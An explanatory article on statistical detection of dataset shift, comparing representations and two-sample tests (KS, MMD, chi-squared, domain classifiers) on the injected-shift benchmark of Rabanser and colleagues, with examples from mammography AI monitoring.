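# Which Representation and Which Statistical Test Detect Dataset Shift: Comparisons on Injected Shifts

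## What a shift detector does and how two detectors are compared

Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to build a machine-learning model and the data it receives in use. Shift can make the model's predictions less accurate without causing an error message, because the model returns an output for any input. A shift detector is a statistical procedure that compares a sample of new inputs with a sample of inputs known to be normal, and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than chance would explain. It does not need labels, which are the correct answers for the new inputs.

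*Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) found that the share of women an AI breast screening system would have recalled for further examination roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography machines. Such upgrades are routine, and *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) counted seven models among 498 British mammography systems, with two to seven versions of the workstation software in use on each model. The audit also describes an upgrade that multiplied an AI system's recalls although the change in the images was barely visible. Replacing the machine can instead reduce the number of images flagged. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested one commercial AI system on 22,673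 Swiss mammograms from three devices. At the same threshold, the system flagged 23.5% of the images from a Siemens machine and 5.0% of those from a Philips machine, and it missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on the Philips images.

A hospital that waits for outcomes will learn of such a change late. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an evaluation of Google's mammography system, used 39 months of follow-up in its retrospective part. In the live trial at 12 sites that followed, the team found a distribution shift and had to recalibrate the threshold. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review that found a post-deployment surveillance plan for only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and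 Drug Administration.

### Two steps and two kinds of error

Let p(x) be the distribution behind the reference sample, the inputs known to be normal, and q(x) the distribution behind the test sample, the newly arrived inputs without labels. Many papers call the two samples source and target. The detector has to decide between two hypotheses:

H₀: p(x) = q(x)

Hₐ: p(x) ≠ q(x)

Statisticians solved this problem long ago for a single measured quantity, but a mammogram consists of millions of pixel values, and general-purpose tests lose much of their sensitivity in so many dimensions. The comparison in *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018; conference version 2019) therefore splits detection into two steps. First, a function φ reduces each input to a short representation, perhaps a few dozen numbers. Then a two-sample test compares the representations of the reference sample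 with those of the test sample. A practitioner has to choose a pair consisting of one representation and one test.

Rabanser and colleagues fitted φ on training data and took the reference sample from data held out of training. This separation matters because a network is usually more confident about images it has trained on than about new ones, so its outputs on the two would differ even without a shift.

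The test summarizes the difference between the samples as one number, the statistic. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least that large if H₀ is true. In the procedure that Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) describe in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, the user chooses a significance level α in advance, usually 5%, and rejects H₀ when the p-value is below α.

A test may reject when nothing has shifted. The false-alarm rate is the share of no-shift runs in which this happens, and in a sound test it should be about α. A monitor that runs one independent test a day at the 5% level will therefore raise a false alarm roughly every twenty days. The test may also miss a real shift. The detection rate is the share of runs with a real shift in which the test rejects. Statisticians call this rate power, and Rabanser and colleagues call it detection accuracy.

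### Covariate shift and label shift

Each input x has a true label y, whether or not anyone knows it yet. Under covariate shift the inputs change while the relation between input and label stays as it was:

q(x, y) = q(x) p(y|x)

Dolin and colleagues give changes in patient demographics and data collection as examples. A new scanner is another example, at least roughly, though *Causality matters in medical imaging* uses the narrower term "acquisition shift" for the effect of different scanners or imaging protocols.

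Under label shift, which medical papers often call prevalence shift, the classes become more or less common while each class looks the same as before:

q(x, y) = q(y) p(x|y)

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses the standard example of seasonal flu to show why the distinction between covariate shift and label shift matters. During an epidemic, a larger share of coughing patients has pneumonia, so p(y|x) rises, where x is the cough and y is pneumonia. Anyone who assumed covariate shift would wrongly hold p(y|x) fixed. The label-shift assumption fits because the symptoms of pneumonia, p(x|y), have not changed.

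Either kind of shift normally changes p(x), so a test on the inputs can detect both, but a rejection alone does not show which one occurred. No test on unlabelled inputs can detect concept drift as Dolin and colleagues define it, where p(y|x) changes while p(x) stays the same, for instance after a change in medical guidelines.

### From an input to a representation

The baseline uses no reduction and runs the test on the raw inputs. Each input has D numbers, so a grey-scale image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784. A reduction is worth using only if it detects more than this baseline does.

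Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variance, and so on. Keeping the first K directions reduces each input to K uncorrelated numbers. With K = 32, Rabanser and colleagues retained about 80% of the variance in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

Sparse random projection saves the work of finding good directions. It multiplies the input by a random D × K matrix whose entries are +√(v/K) or −√(v/K), each with probability 1/(2v), and otherwise zero. With v = √D, only about one entry in 28 differs from zero for a 784-pixel image. (Rabanser and colleagues print v = 1/√D, which would give probabilities above one.)

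An autoencoder consists of an encoder network φ that compresses the input into a short code and a decoder network ψ that rebuilds the input from the code. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared reconstruction error ‖x − ψ(φ(x))‖², and the code then serves as the representation. An untrained autoencoder keeps its random starting weights, so its encoder acts as a nonlinear random projection. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical AI systems degrade, also covers a simpler use of a trained autoencoder, in which a marked rise in reconstruction error on new data signals a shift.

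The deployed classifier being monitored is another reduction that is already available. Its soft outputs are the probabilities it assigns to each of the C classes for a given input. Rabanser and colleagues call this representation BBSDs, after "black box shift detection". BBSDh is the hard output, which is only the most probable class.

The form of the representation limits the choice of test:

| Representation | What remains of each input | Tests that fit |
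|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | D numbers | Per-dimension KS, MMD |
| PCA, sparse random projection, autoencoder codes | K numbers | Per-dimension KS, MMD |
| Soft label-classifier outputs | C probabilities | Per-dimension KS, MMD |
| Hard label-classifier output | One class name | Chi-squared |
| Output of a domain classifier | A guess: reference or test | Binomial |

### The tests

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test handles one dimension at a time. For every value z, take the share of the reference sample at or below z and the share of the test sample at or below z. The statistic is the largest gap between these two cumulative curves:

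Z = sup_z |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|

A representation with K dimensions gives K such tests, and running each at level α would raise the overall false-alarm rate well above α. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by rejecting H₀ only if the smallest of the K p-values is below α/K. This keeps the overall rate at or below α however the dimensions depend on one another. The correction reduces sensitivity, though less than dividing by K might suggest. With 100 inputs in each sample, the usual large-sample formula puts the gap needed for rejection at about 0.19 for one dimension, 0.27 for 32 dimensions and 0.32 for 784. A more serious limit is that per-dimension KS tests each dimension separately, so it cannot detect a shift in which two dimensions become correlated while each keeps its own distribution.

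The MMD test takes all dimensions together. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define the maximum mean discrepancy as the largest difference in average value that any function from a chosen class of smooth functions can show between two distributions. In practice one computes it from a kernel κ, a measure of similarity between two points. For n reference points x and m test points x′, the unbiased estimate is

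MMD² = 1/(n(n−1)) · Σᵢ≠ⱼ κ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(m(m−1)) · Σᵢ≠ⱼ κ(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ) − 2/(nm) · Σᵢ Σⱼ κ(xᵢ, x′ⱼ)

MMD² is the average similarity within the reference sample, plus the average similarity within the test sample, minus twice the average similarity between the two. If both samples come from the same distribution, these terms cancel, apart from chance variation. Rabanser and colleagues used the kernel κ(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), with σ set to the median distance between points in the pooled data; later researchers learned the kernel from the data instead. To get a p-value, one shuffles the pooled points many times, splits them into two groups of the original sizes each time, and counts how often the shuffled MMD² is at least as large as the observed one. With this kernel, the true MMD² is zero only when p = q, so in principle the test can detect any difference between the distributions, but its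 computing time grows with the square of the sample size.

For hard predicted classes there is Pearson's chi-squared test. Write the class counts into a table with one row for each sample and one column for each of the C classes. The expected count Eᵢⱼ is the row total times the column total, divided by the grand total, and the statistic adds up the departures of the observed counts Oᵢⱼ from it:

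X² = Σᵢ Σⱼ (Oᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)² / Eᵢⱼ

Without a shift, X² follows approximately a chi-squared distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom.

The domain-classifier test combines reduction and testing. It takes equal numbers of inputs from both samples, labels each with its origin, shuffles them, trains a classifier on one half to distinguish reference from test inputs, and counts the correct predictions on the other half. If p = q, the classifier can do no better than chance, so the number of correct predictions among N held-out inputs follows the binomial distribution Bin(N, 0.5). At the 5% level, a test for accuracy above chance detects a shift if at least 59 of 100 predictions are correct, or at least 527 of 1,000.

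Lopez-Paz and Oquab derive an approximate formula for the power of this test. If the trained classifier's true accuracy at telling the samples apart is 55%, the formula gives a detection rate of about 26% with 100 held-out inputs and 94% with 1,000. Data used for training cannot be used for testing, and a flexible classifier needs more training data, so the method is at a disadvantage when the test sample is small.

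### Why a classifier's outputs can reveal a shift

The case for using a model trained to recognise pneumonia to detect changes in its inputs comes from Lipton and colleagues and depends on label shift. It is not obvious without their argument that such a model would detect these changes well.

Let ŷ = f(x) be the predicted class. The prediction depends on the true class only through the input, and under label shift the inputs of each class look the same as before. So the classifier's habits of error carry over unchanged: q(ŷ|y) = p(ŷ|y). Summing over the true classes gives the frequency of each prediction,

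p(ŷ) = Σ_y p(ŷ|y) p(y) and q(ŷ) = Σ_y p(ŷ|y) q(y)

Under label shift, the change in predicted label frequencies equals the matrix of the values p(ŷ|y), a form of the confusion matrix, multiplied by the change in true label frequencies. If that matrix is invertible, the predicted frequencies change exactly when the true frequencies do. Since p(x) can change only if p(y) does, any change in the input distribution must then change the predicted frequencies.

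Suppose a classifier flags 80% of pneumonia cases and 10% of healthy patients. If the true prevalence rises from 1% to 5%, the share of patients it flags rises from 10.7% to 13.5%. Both shares are far from the true prevalence, but the change is still visible. The classifier's errors shrink the change from four percentage points to 2.8, because the change in prevalence is multiplied by 0.7, the difference between the two flag rates. If the two rates were equal, the confusion matrix would not be invertible and the flagged share would stay the same when prevalence changed.

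The argument requires invertibility, which one can check on labelled held-out examples, and it requires that every class in the new data occurred in the training data. Invertibility fails, for instance, when a class is so rare that the classifier never predicts it. Soft outputs may still work in that case, because the predicted probability of the rare class can rise for examples of that class without ever becoming the largest.

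Lipton and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by removing a share of the fives from one of the two samples. With no fives removed, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should when there is no shift. With half of them removed, a KS test on the outputs of a small network detected the change more often than a kernel test on the raw pixels. It did nearly as well as a test that used the true labels, which are unavailable in practice. With 80% removed, the network detected the change far less often after one pass through the training data than after five.

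None of this covers covariate shift. For that case, Lipton and colleagues prove only that if the inputs have not changed, the predictions have not either. An alarm is therefore evidence of some kind of change, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing changed.

### How a reduction can hide a shift

The same gap exists for every reduction that maps different inputs to the same representation. Let φ keep the first of two numbers, φ(x) = x₁, with a and b independent standard normal variables:

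Reference inputs: x = (a, b)
Test inputs: x = (a, b + 3)

The inputs have shifted, but φ(x) has the same distribution in both samples, so the test will reject at its false-alarm rate however many inputs arrive. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but speculate that such cases are exceedingly unlikely unless an adversary constructs them. That is plausible when the representation hides the shift completely, but a representation can also hide a shift partially. PCA discards the directions in which the original data varied little, and a good digit classifier has learned to give the same answer for a slightly tilted seven. Shifts of these kinds may change φ(x) only slightly, and the detector then needs many more inputs to find them.

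### Comparing two detectors

To compare pairs of representation and test on shifts known to be real, experimenters inject a change into the test sample, repeat the draw many times and record the detection rate at several sample sizes. Lopez-Paz and Oquab prefer the most powerful test among those that stay within the prescribed significance level. The significance level is easy to neglect, but a test that rejects in 15% of runs without any shift will also show a high detection rate, and the problem is visible only in its false-alarm rate.

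*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares detectors this way, using one collection of aerial images as the reference and another as the new data. Detection rates generally rose with the number of images per window. The Cramér-von Mises test is related to the KS test, but it adds up the squared gaps between the two cumulative curves instead of taking the largest gap. It detected the change consistently even with the smallest window, while other methods needed more images.

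Gretton and colleagues show that, without assumptions about how the distributions p and q differ, no test can guarantee a high detection rate at a fixed sample size. In their example, q picks at random from a list of m² points drawn from p. At least 60% of the time, m draws from q contain no repeats and are indistinguishable from m draws from p, even though p may be continuous and q is limited to a finite list. A ranking of detectors is therefore established only for the shifts and sample sizes behind it, and extending it to others takes further evidence.

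Detection rates also don't measure whether the shift hurt the model's performance. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) faults shift detectors for raising alarms when the model performs as well as before. Dolin and colleagues treat harm as a separate hypothesis, that performance has dropped by more than a tolerance the user sets. Testing this hypothesis directly requires labels, and in their scheme a significant change in the data prompts that test.

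## Building a test bench of injected shifts

A test bench for shift detectors consists of a clean dataset and a set of procedures for changing it. Several later researchers have started from the one Rabanser and colleagues built. Kübler, Stimper and colleagues (2022), in *AutoML Two-Sample Test*, reran it to try out new tests. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, rebuilt part of it to check their software before turning to data from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer.

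### Dividing the data

Rabanser and colleagues pooled each dataset and split it at random. They used 50,000 of the 70,000 digits in MNIST for training and 10,000 each for validation and testing. They split the 60,000 photographs in CIFAR-10 into 40,000, 10,000 and 10,000. They used the training images only to fit the reductions, drew the reference sample from the validation images, and applied the injected shift only to the test images.

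The detectors detected a shift between MNIST's official training and test images even when none had been injected. Rabanser and colleagues traced much of the difference to the sixes, which lean slightly to the right in the training images and are more open and centred in the test images. A KS test comparing the two sets of sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. Using the official split would have added this difference to every injected shift.

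PCA, sparse random projection and the two autoencoders each reduce an image to 32 numbers. The autoencoders have three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. The label classifier is a ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, and its soft outputs are ten probabilities. The domain classifier has the same architecture but trains on far fewer images. It uses half of the images in the two samples under comparison, so with 100 images in each sample it trains on 100, while the label classifier and the trained autoencoder train on 40,000 or 50,000.

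The test sample contains 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000 or 10,000 images. Kernel tests use samples of at most 1,000 because of their computing time. In their rerun, Kübler and colleagues drew as many reference images as test images. The significance level is 5% throughout.

The length of the representation matters a great deal at the smallest sample size. With ten images in each sample, the KS statistic can only be a multiple of 0.1. After the Bonferroni correction, detecting a shift with exact p-values requires a gap of 0.8 for the ten soft outputs, 0.9 for a 32-number representation, and complete separation on at least one pixel for the 784 raw pixels of an MNIST image. Pullu and colleagues reproduced the published detection rates of three pairs with an average error of 3 to 5 percentage points, but were off by 14 points for sparse random projection with ten images. They attribute that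 error to the coarse steps of the KS statistic, but cannot fully explain a similar error at 1,000 images.

### The ten injections

| Injected shift | Change to the test sample | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise: small, medium, large | Random noise on the pixels of the affected images | Standard deviation 1, 10, 100 |
| Image transformation: small | Random rotation, translation along both axes and zoom-in, in combination | 10°, 5%, 10% |
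| Image transformation: medium | The same | 40°, 20%, 20% |
| Image transformation: large | The same | 90°, 40%, 40% |
| Adversarial | Small pixel changes that mislead a classifier | Fast gradient sign method (FGSM) |
| Knock-out | Removal of images of class 0 | 10%, 50% or 100% of that class |
| Medium image + knock-out | Medium transformation of half the images, plus knock-out | Only the knock-out varies |
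| Only zeros + medium image | Class 0 alone remains, and some of its images undergo the medium transformation | Only the transformed fraction varies |

Class 0 is the digit zero in MNIST and aeroplanes in CIFAR-10. Noise and transformation each have three strengths, which count as separate types, so there are ten types of shift in total. Unless the table gives another rule, the experimenters apply each shift to 10%, 50% or 100% of the test sample.

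Rabanser and colleagues do not give the pixel scale for the noise. On a scale from 0 to 1, their small noise, with a standard deviation of 1, would obscure the image, but their best pair detected it in only 10% of runs with 10,000 images. The settings therefore almost certainly refer to the 0–255 scale, where the three strengths are about 0.4%, 4% and 39% of the full range. The *GaussianNoise* function in the machine-learning library PyTorch uses the 0–1 scale whatever the image format, so the equivalent values for repeating the experiment there are 0.004, 0.04 and 0.39.

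FGSM moves every pixel by the same small amount ε, up or down, in whichever direction increases the classifier's error:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here L is the classifier's loss on image x with label y. The 2019 recipe specifies neither ε nor the network under attack. The second omission is a problem because the label classifier's outputs are also one of the representations being compared. If the attack targets that classifier, it changes the same outputs that the detector measures.

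### What the affected fraction controls

Let r(x) be the distribution of altered images and δ the affected fraction. The test sample then comes from a mixture:

q(x) = (1 − δ) p(x) + δ r(x)

q(x) − p(x) = δ (r(x) − p(x))

Every gap between the cumulative curves is proportional to δ, the fraction of images affected. The smallest gap a KS test can detect is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so the number of images needed grows roughly as 1/δ². If a test detects a shift from n images when all are affected, it needs about 4n when half are affected and 100n when 10% are.

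The rerun by Pullu and colleagues fits this rule well. For Gaussian noise, the median p-value of the per-dimension KS test on raw pixels fell below 0.05 with 50 or more images when all were affected, and with 200 or more when half were. When 10% were affected, it fell below 0.05 only at 10,000 images. The rule predicts 5,000 for that case, which lies between the two largest sizes they tried.

For knock-out shifts, δ has a different scale because it is the fraction of one class that is removed. Removing 10% of the zeros takes away only about 1% of the test sample and lowers the share of zeros from 10% to 9.1%. Removing half lowers it to 5.3%. Even a test that used the true labels would need about 16,000 images in each sample to detect the 10% removal 80% of the time. The bench stops at 10,000, so no detector could have done well on this shift. The same test would need about 500 images per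 sample to detect the removal of half the zeros, and about 70 to detect the removal of all of them.

The combined shifts, by contrast, are large even at the 10% setting. *Medium image + knock-out* still transforms half of all images. *Only zeros + medium image* removes nine of the ten classes at every setting, and ten images drawn at random from MNIST would all be zeros only about once in ten billion draws. An average over "10% affected" therefore mixes nearly undetectable shifts with ones that are easy to detect.

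### Counting the trials

For one shift type, one pair and one sample size, the design gives

3 fractions × 2 datasets × 5 random splits = 30 runs

and an average over all ten types rests on 300. A rate for one type can therefore move only in steps of 3.3 percentage points. Kübler and colleagues mention 33 shift experiments per dataset, three more than ten types at three fractions, but their overall rates match the mean of the ten types. For soft label-classifier outputs in the 2019 study, the mean of the ten printed rates equals the printed average at 1,000 images (70%), while at 100 images it is 49% against a printed 47%.

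The 30 runs include both MNIST and CIFAR-10, so a rate of 50% could mean that a pair detects the shift every time on MNIST and never on CIFAR-10. One conference reviewer of Rabanser and colleagues called the averaging over the two datasets odd, and another asked how they had obtained "detection accuracy". Pullu and colleagues reported the datasets separately. For combined shifts at 1,000 images, all three of their tests reached 100% on MNIST and about 60% on CIFAR-10. Pooling the datasets would have given about 80% and hidden this difference.

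The five splits are also not fully independent. Rabanser and colleagues kept the training images fixed and redistributed only the remaining 20,000 between validation and test. At a sample size of 10,000, every run therefore uses the same 20,000 images, apart from any that the knock-out removes. The splits also don't show how much the results would change if the classifier were retrained on different images.

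### Design choices and what they reveal

Altering pixels gives the experimenter exact control over the strength of a shift and works with any image dataset. But the altered images may look like nothing in the reference sample, and few deployed systems will encounter a digit rotated by 90 degrees. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, instead resampled real images, changing only the proportions of different groups in the test sample. About 40% of the chest X-rays in one of their datasets come from one scanner and 60% from another, and they varied this mix. They also varied the share of women and the share of patients with a disease. Resampling gives up some control, because patients from one scanner may also differ in age or illness, and a detector may react to those differences.

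Another option is to compare two datasets that different people collected. *Likelihood Ratio Tests by Kernel Gaussian Embedding* (2025), for example, compares CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-10.1, a later test set with the same classes. It also compares real digits with machine-generated ones. Besides their ten injections, Rabanser and colleagues used COIL-100, a collection of objects photographed from all sides, with angles from 0° to 175° as the reference and 180° to 355° as the new data. Such shifts are realistic, but each comes at a single strength, so they don't show where a detector begins to fail. The COIL-100 experiment did include a good control, in which the experimenters shuffled the angles and the detector no longer raised an alarm.

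A test bench needs to cover the shift strengths and sample sizes at which detectors differ. *MAGDiff* (2023) proposes a representation based on a network's internal activations and tests it with finely graded noise. With about 1,000 images or with strong noise, both this representation and its competitor detected every shift. They differed only with smaller samples and weaker noise.

A test bench also needs a way to score detectors. Rabanser and colleagues count rejections at a fixed significance level, which is what a user of the alarm will experience. The alternative is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a shifted batch of inputs receives a higher alarm score than an unshifted one, estimated over many batches of both kinds. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC needs no threshold, so it can be used to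 compare methods that produce no p-value, but it cannot show whether a threshold was badly chosen.

The sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects both samples onto random directions and averages the distances between the projections, illustrates the difference between the two scores. In the Trendyol data with strong injected changes, Pullu and colleagues found that it had a correlation of 0.82 with the true size of the change. At its fixed threshold, however, it also raised an alarm in about 10% of the batches without an injection. Its AUROC would reflect how well it tracks the change but not how often it raises false alarms at that threshold.

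Benches also differ in the size of the reference sample. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, compare a small window of recent inputs with a much larger reference set, as a deployed monitor would. They warn that using only part of the reference set reduces performance, and that ordinary two-sample tests must process the whole set again for every window. For a KS test on one dimension with 100 test images, raising the reference sample from 100 to 2,000 images lowers the gap needed for rejection from 0.19 to 0.14, and adding more images would hardly lower it further. With equal samples, reaching 0.14 would take about 190 images in each. Results from equal samples therefore understate what a hospital with a large archive could detect.

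Finally, the experimenter must decide what counts as one observation. A mammography exam usually has four images that resemble one another. Roschewitz and colleagues kept one exam per patient, drew whole exams, and shuffled whole exams when computing p-values for the kernel test. Treating the images as independent would raise the false-alarm rate. If a measured quantity has a correlation of 0.5 between images of the same exam, the variance of its mean is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 times what it would be if the images were independent. A comparison of means at the 5% level that ignored this correlation would give a false alarm in about 21% of runs. Roschewitz and colleagues also repeated each draw 200 times, whereas the 2019 design has five splits.

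### Construction errors and their symptoms

Many errors show up only in runs without a shift. If PCA is fitted to the 100 test images instead of to separate training data, its 32 directions follow the accidental variation in those images. The test images then spread out further along these directions than the reference images do, so the detector rejects even though nothing has shifted, most often when samples are small. A domain classifier scored on its own training images fails in the same way.

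Rabanser and colleagues included runs without a shift, but five splits of two datasets give only ten such runs for each pair and sample size. A test with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would raise no alarms in ten independent runs about 11% of the time. Pullu and colleagues made 60 comparisons without a shift at each sample size. The false-alarm rate of a fast approximation of the MMD test stayed compatible with 5%, but the sliced Wasserstein distance with its fixed threshold raised false alarms in 50% to 100% of runs. Sixty runs are enough to expose a failure that large but too few to estimate a false-alarm rate precisely, since three alarms in 60 are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 14%.

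The injection itself may leave an artefact that is easier to detect than the intended shift. The symptom is that a detector succeeds on a shift it should not be able to detect. Pullu and colleagues found an example in a public collection of artificial data streams, in which the relation between inputs and class changes while the distribution of the inputs stays the same. Simple tests on one column at a time should detect nothing in these streams, and that was the result in four of the five families. In the fifth, the tests detected the change every time. The software that generated that family had also rescaled the column containing the class.

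Faint noise on MNIST may cause a similar problem. Many pixels near the border are exactly zero in almost every image. Continuous noise, however weak, makes about half of those values positive, which creates a KS gap of about 0.5. With 50 images in each sample, the per-dimension KS test on 784 pixels needs a gap of about 0.46, so it can detect noise too faint to see because the original background was perfectly black. Camera images already contain noise, so the same faint noise would be much harder to detect in them. Rotation also needs care because it leaves empty corners in a photograph, and a detector may respond to whatever the software fills them with.

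Both samples must also be drawn the same way. Pullu and colleagues ran a per-dimension KS test on the Trendyol table of 137.5 million rows, comparing the first 10,000 reference rows with the first 20,000 rows of each new batch. The test reported a shift in every batch, with or without an injection. Two identifier columns, one with 5.9 million distinct values, showed a gap of about 0.20 between the samples regardless of the injection, while the injected change produced a gap of only 0.06 in its own column. The team did not establish whether the identifiers or the unequal sampling caused the larger gap. They suggest removing such columns or drawing both samples the same way.

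Checks on the data can catch some of these faults before any detector runs. In the same table, 148 of 158 numeric columns contained only zeros, including those that had seemed the natural places for an injection. After injecting, the team verified that the share of changed labels was within 5% of the planned share and that no label had changed where the injection was inactive. They also compared summary statistics of the other columns before and after the injection began, and checked that two measures of the injection's strength agreed.

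One of the 50 batches set off alarms in every scenario although it contained no injected change. Its rows described product collections that were 19% larger on average than those in the reference, while the neighbouring batches differed from the reference by less than 2%. The alarms counted as false in the scoring, but the detector had found a real difference in the original data.

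## Choosing a pair on average performance: the 2019 grid

Rabanser and colleagues tried 14 pairs of representation and test on their ten injected shifts. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each pair detected the shift, at four of the eight sample sizes. Each percentage is an average over all shift types, all fractions of data affected and both datasets.

| Test | Representation | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
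|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-dimension KS | Raw pixels | 3 | 36 | 54 | 72 |
| | PCA | 11 | 36 | 54 | 63 |
| | Sparse random projection | 15 | 27 | 55 | 68 |
| | Untrained autoencoder | 12 | 33 | 56 | 77 |
| | Trained autoencoder | 18 | 38 | 55 | 69 |
| | Soft label-classifier outputs | 19 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| Chi-squared | Hard label-classifier output | 3 | 22 | 46 | 57 |
| Binomial | Domain classifier | 1 | 21 | 51 | 67 |
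| MMD | Raw pixels | 14 | 28 | 55 | – |
| | PCA | 15 | 38 | 55 | – |
| | Sparse random projection | 12 | 31 | 54 | – |
| | Untrained autoencoder | 20 | 43 | 61 | – |
| | Trained autoencoder | 18 | 38 | 59 | – |
| | Soft label-classifier outputs | 16 | 35 | 50 | – |

Soft label-classifier outputs with per-dimension KS are the best pair at every size from 20 images up. With ten images, the untrained autoencoder with MMD is one point ahead, or about three runs in 300. The domain classifier starts at 1% and improves a great deal with more samples. Rabanser and colleagues write that it catches up, but at 10,000 images it is still 12 points behind the soft outputs and ahead of only PCA and the hard outputs.

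The soft outputs' lead looks larger when measured by the number of images needed to reach a given detection rate. In the 2019 results, soft outputs reached 47% with 50 images, while raw pixels and the trained autoencoder needed 500 images to reach the same rate under the same test. Dataiku's *Drift Detectors Benchmark*, which adapts the 2019 code to tabular data, also gives higher scores to detectors that need fewer samples.

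### Why ten images defeat some pairs

Some of the low rates in the first column follow from arithmetic, but the calculation depends on the size of the reference sample, which Rabanser and colleagues do not give. Kübler and colleagues describe the tests as comparing 10,000 validation images with 10,000 test images, which gives the reference size only for the largest test sample. The figures below assume that the reference and test samples are the same size unless otherwise noted.

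Take one dimension, with ten reference values and ten new ones. Without a shift, each of the 184,756 ways to divide the 20 pooled values into two groups of ten is equally likely. Only two of these divisions separate the groups completely, so the smallest possible p-value of the KS test is

2 / 184,756 ≈ 0.000011

Forty divisions give a gap of at least 0.9, for a p-value of 0.00022, and 380 give a gap of at least 0.8, for a p-value of 0.0021. With the Bonferroni correction, the p-value must fall below 0.005 for ten class outputs, 0.0016 for 32 numbers and 0.000064 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. The same calculation for larger samples gives the smallest gap that leads to rejection:

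| Numbers per image | 10 images | 20 images | 100 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (class outputs) | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.078 |
| 32 (PCA, projection, autoencoders) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.085 |
| 784 (raw MNIST pixels) | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.102 |

Few shifts completely separate two sets of ten images on even one pixel. When the sample grew to 20 images, the required gap fell to 0.7 and the detection rate for raw pixels rose from 3% to 15%. With ten images in each sample, the test also requires complete separation for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values each. At that sample size, it could never reject for images with more than 4,618 values, and a 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528.

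These limits can shift slightly with how software computes the p-value. A common large-sample approximation gives complete separation a p-value of 0.000019, which is above the CIFAR-10 threshold of 0.000016, so a detector that used it could never raise an alarm on ten raw CIFAR-10 images. A larger reference sample helps much more. When ten new images are compared with 10,000 reference images, the required gaps fall to about 0.52, 0.57 and 0.67 for representations of 10, 32 and 784 numbers.

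The coarse steps also make the KS test stricter than its nominal 5%. With ten images in each sample, its false-alarm rate is at most about 2% for the class outputs and 0.7% for a 32-number representation. The MMD test does not have this limit because it compares a single permutation p-value with 0.05. This probably explains much of its advantage on raw pixels at this sample size, where it detected 14% of shifts and per-dimension KS detected 3%. With 100 images, per-dimension KS detected 36% and MMD 28%.

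The chi-squared test on predicted classes has trouble with ten images too. Suppose that all ten new images are zeros and that one of the ten reference images is a zero. With a perfect classifier,

X² = (10 − 1)²/11 + 9 ≈ 16.4

The threshold for nine degrees of freedom is 16.9, so the test misses a shift that has removed nine of the ten classes. It would reject if the reference sample contained no zeros, which happens in about 35% of draws. A tenth of the runs in the grid inject this shift, so these rejections alone would roughly account for the pair's average of 3%.

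With ten images in each sample, a domain classifier has to learn the difference from ten images and prove it on the other ten. Rabanser and colleagues specify a two-sided binomial test, which rejects when the accuracy is far from 50% in either direction:

| Held-out images | Correct predictions needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 90% |
| 100 | 61 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 532 | 53.2% |
| 10,000 | 5,099 | 51.0% |

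Rabanser and colleagues' 2020 slides give a one-sided test instead, but it still requires at least nine correct predictions out of ten. A classifier with a true accuracy of 80% would reach that only 38% of the time, and a ResNet-18 trained on ten images is unlikely to be that accurate. Without any shift, the two-sided test would reject in 2.1% of runs, so the observed 1% is no evidence that the domain classifier detected anything at this size.

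More data eases both problems because the network learns more and needs a smaller margin over chance. Some of the weakness also comes from the fixed network, since Kübler and colleagues got higher detection rates in 2022 from domain classifiers with automated model selection. Splitting the sample still makes shifts harder to detect. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) compares tests on Blob, a low-dimensional artificial dataset with nine Gaussian clusters. Classifier tests that trained on half the data detected fewer differences than kernel tests that adapt to the data without setting half aside. With 90 points in each sample, every test had a detection rate below 21%, so small samples are a problem even in few dimensions.

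### One test per dimension or one test for all

Rabanser and colleagues expected the Bonferroni correction to put per-dimension KS at a disadvantage, and were surprised that it did about as well as MMD. Averaged over the same six representations, per-dimension KS detected 13% of shifts with ten images, 36% with 100 and 57% with 1,000, while MMD detected 16%, 36% and 56%.

The near tie is partly due to the soft label-classifier outputs, which do far better with KS. Without them, MMD leads KS by 57% to 55% at 1,000 images and by 36% to 34% at 100. These differences are too small to justify choosing one test over the other for every representation, and the pairing of representation and test matters more.

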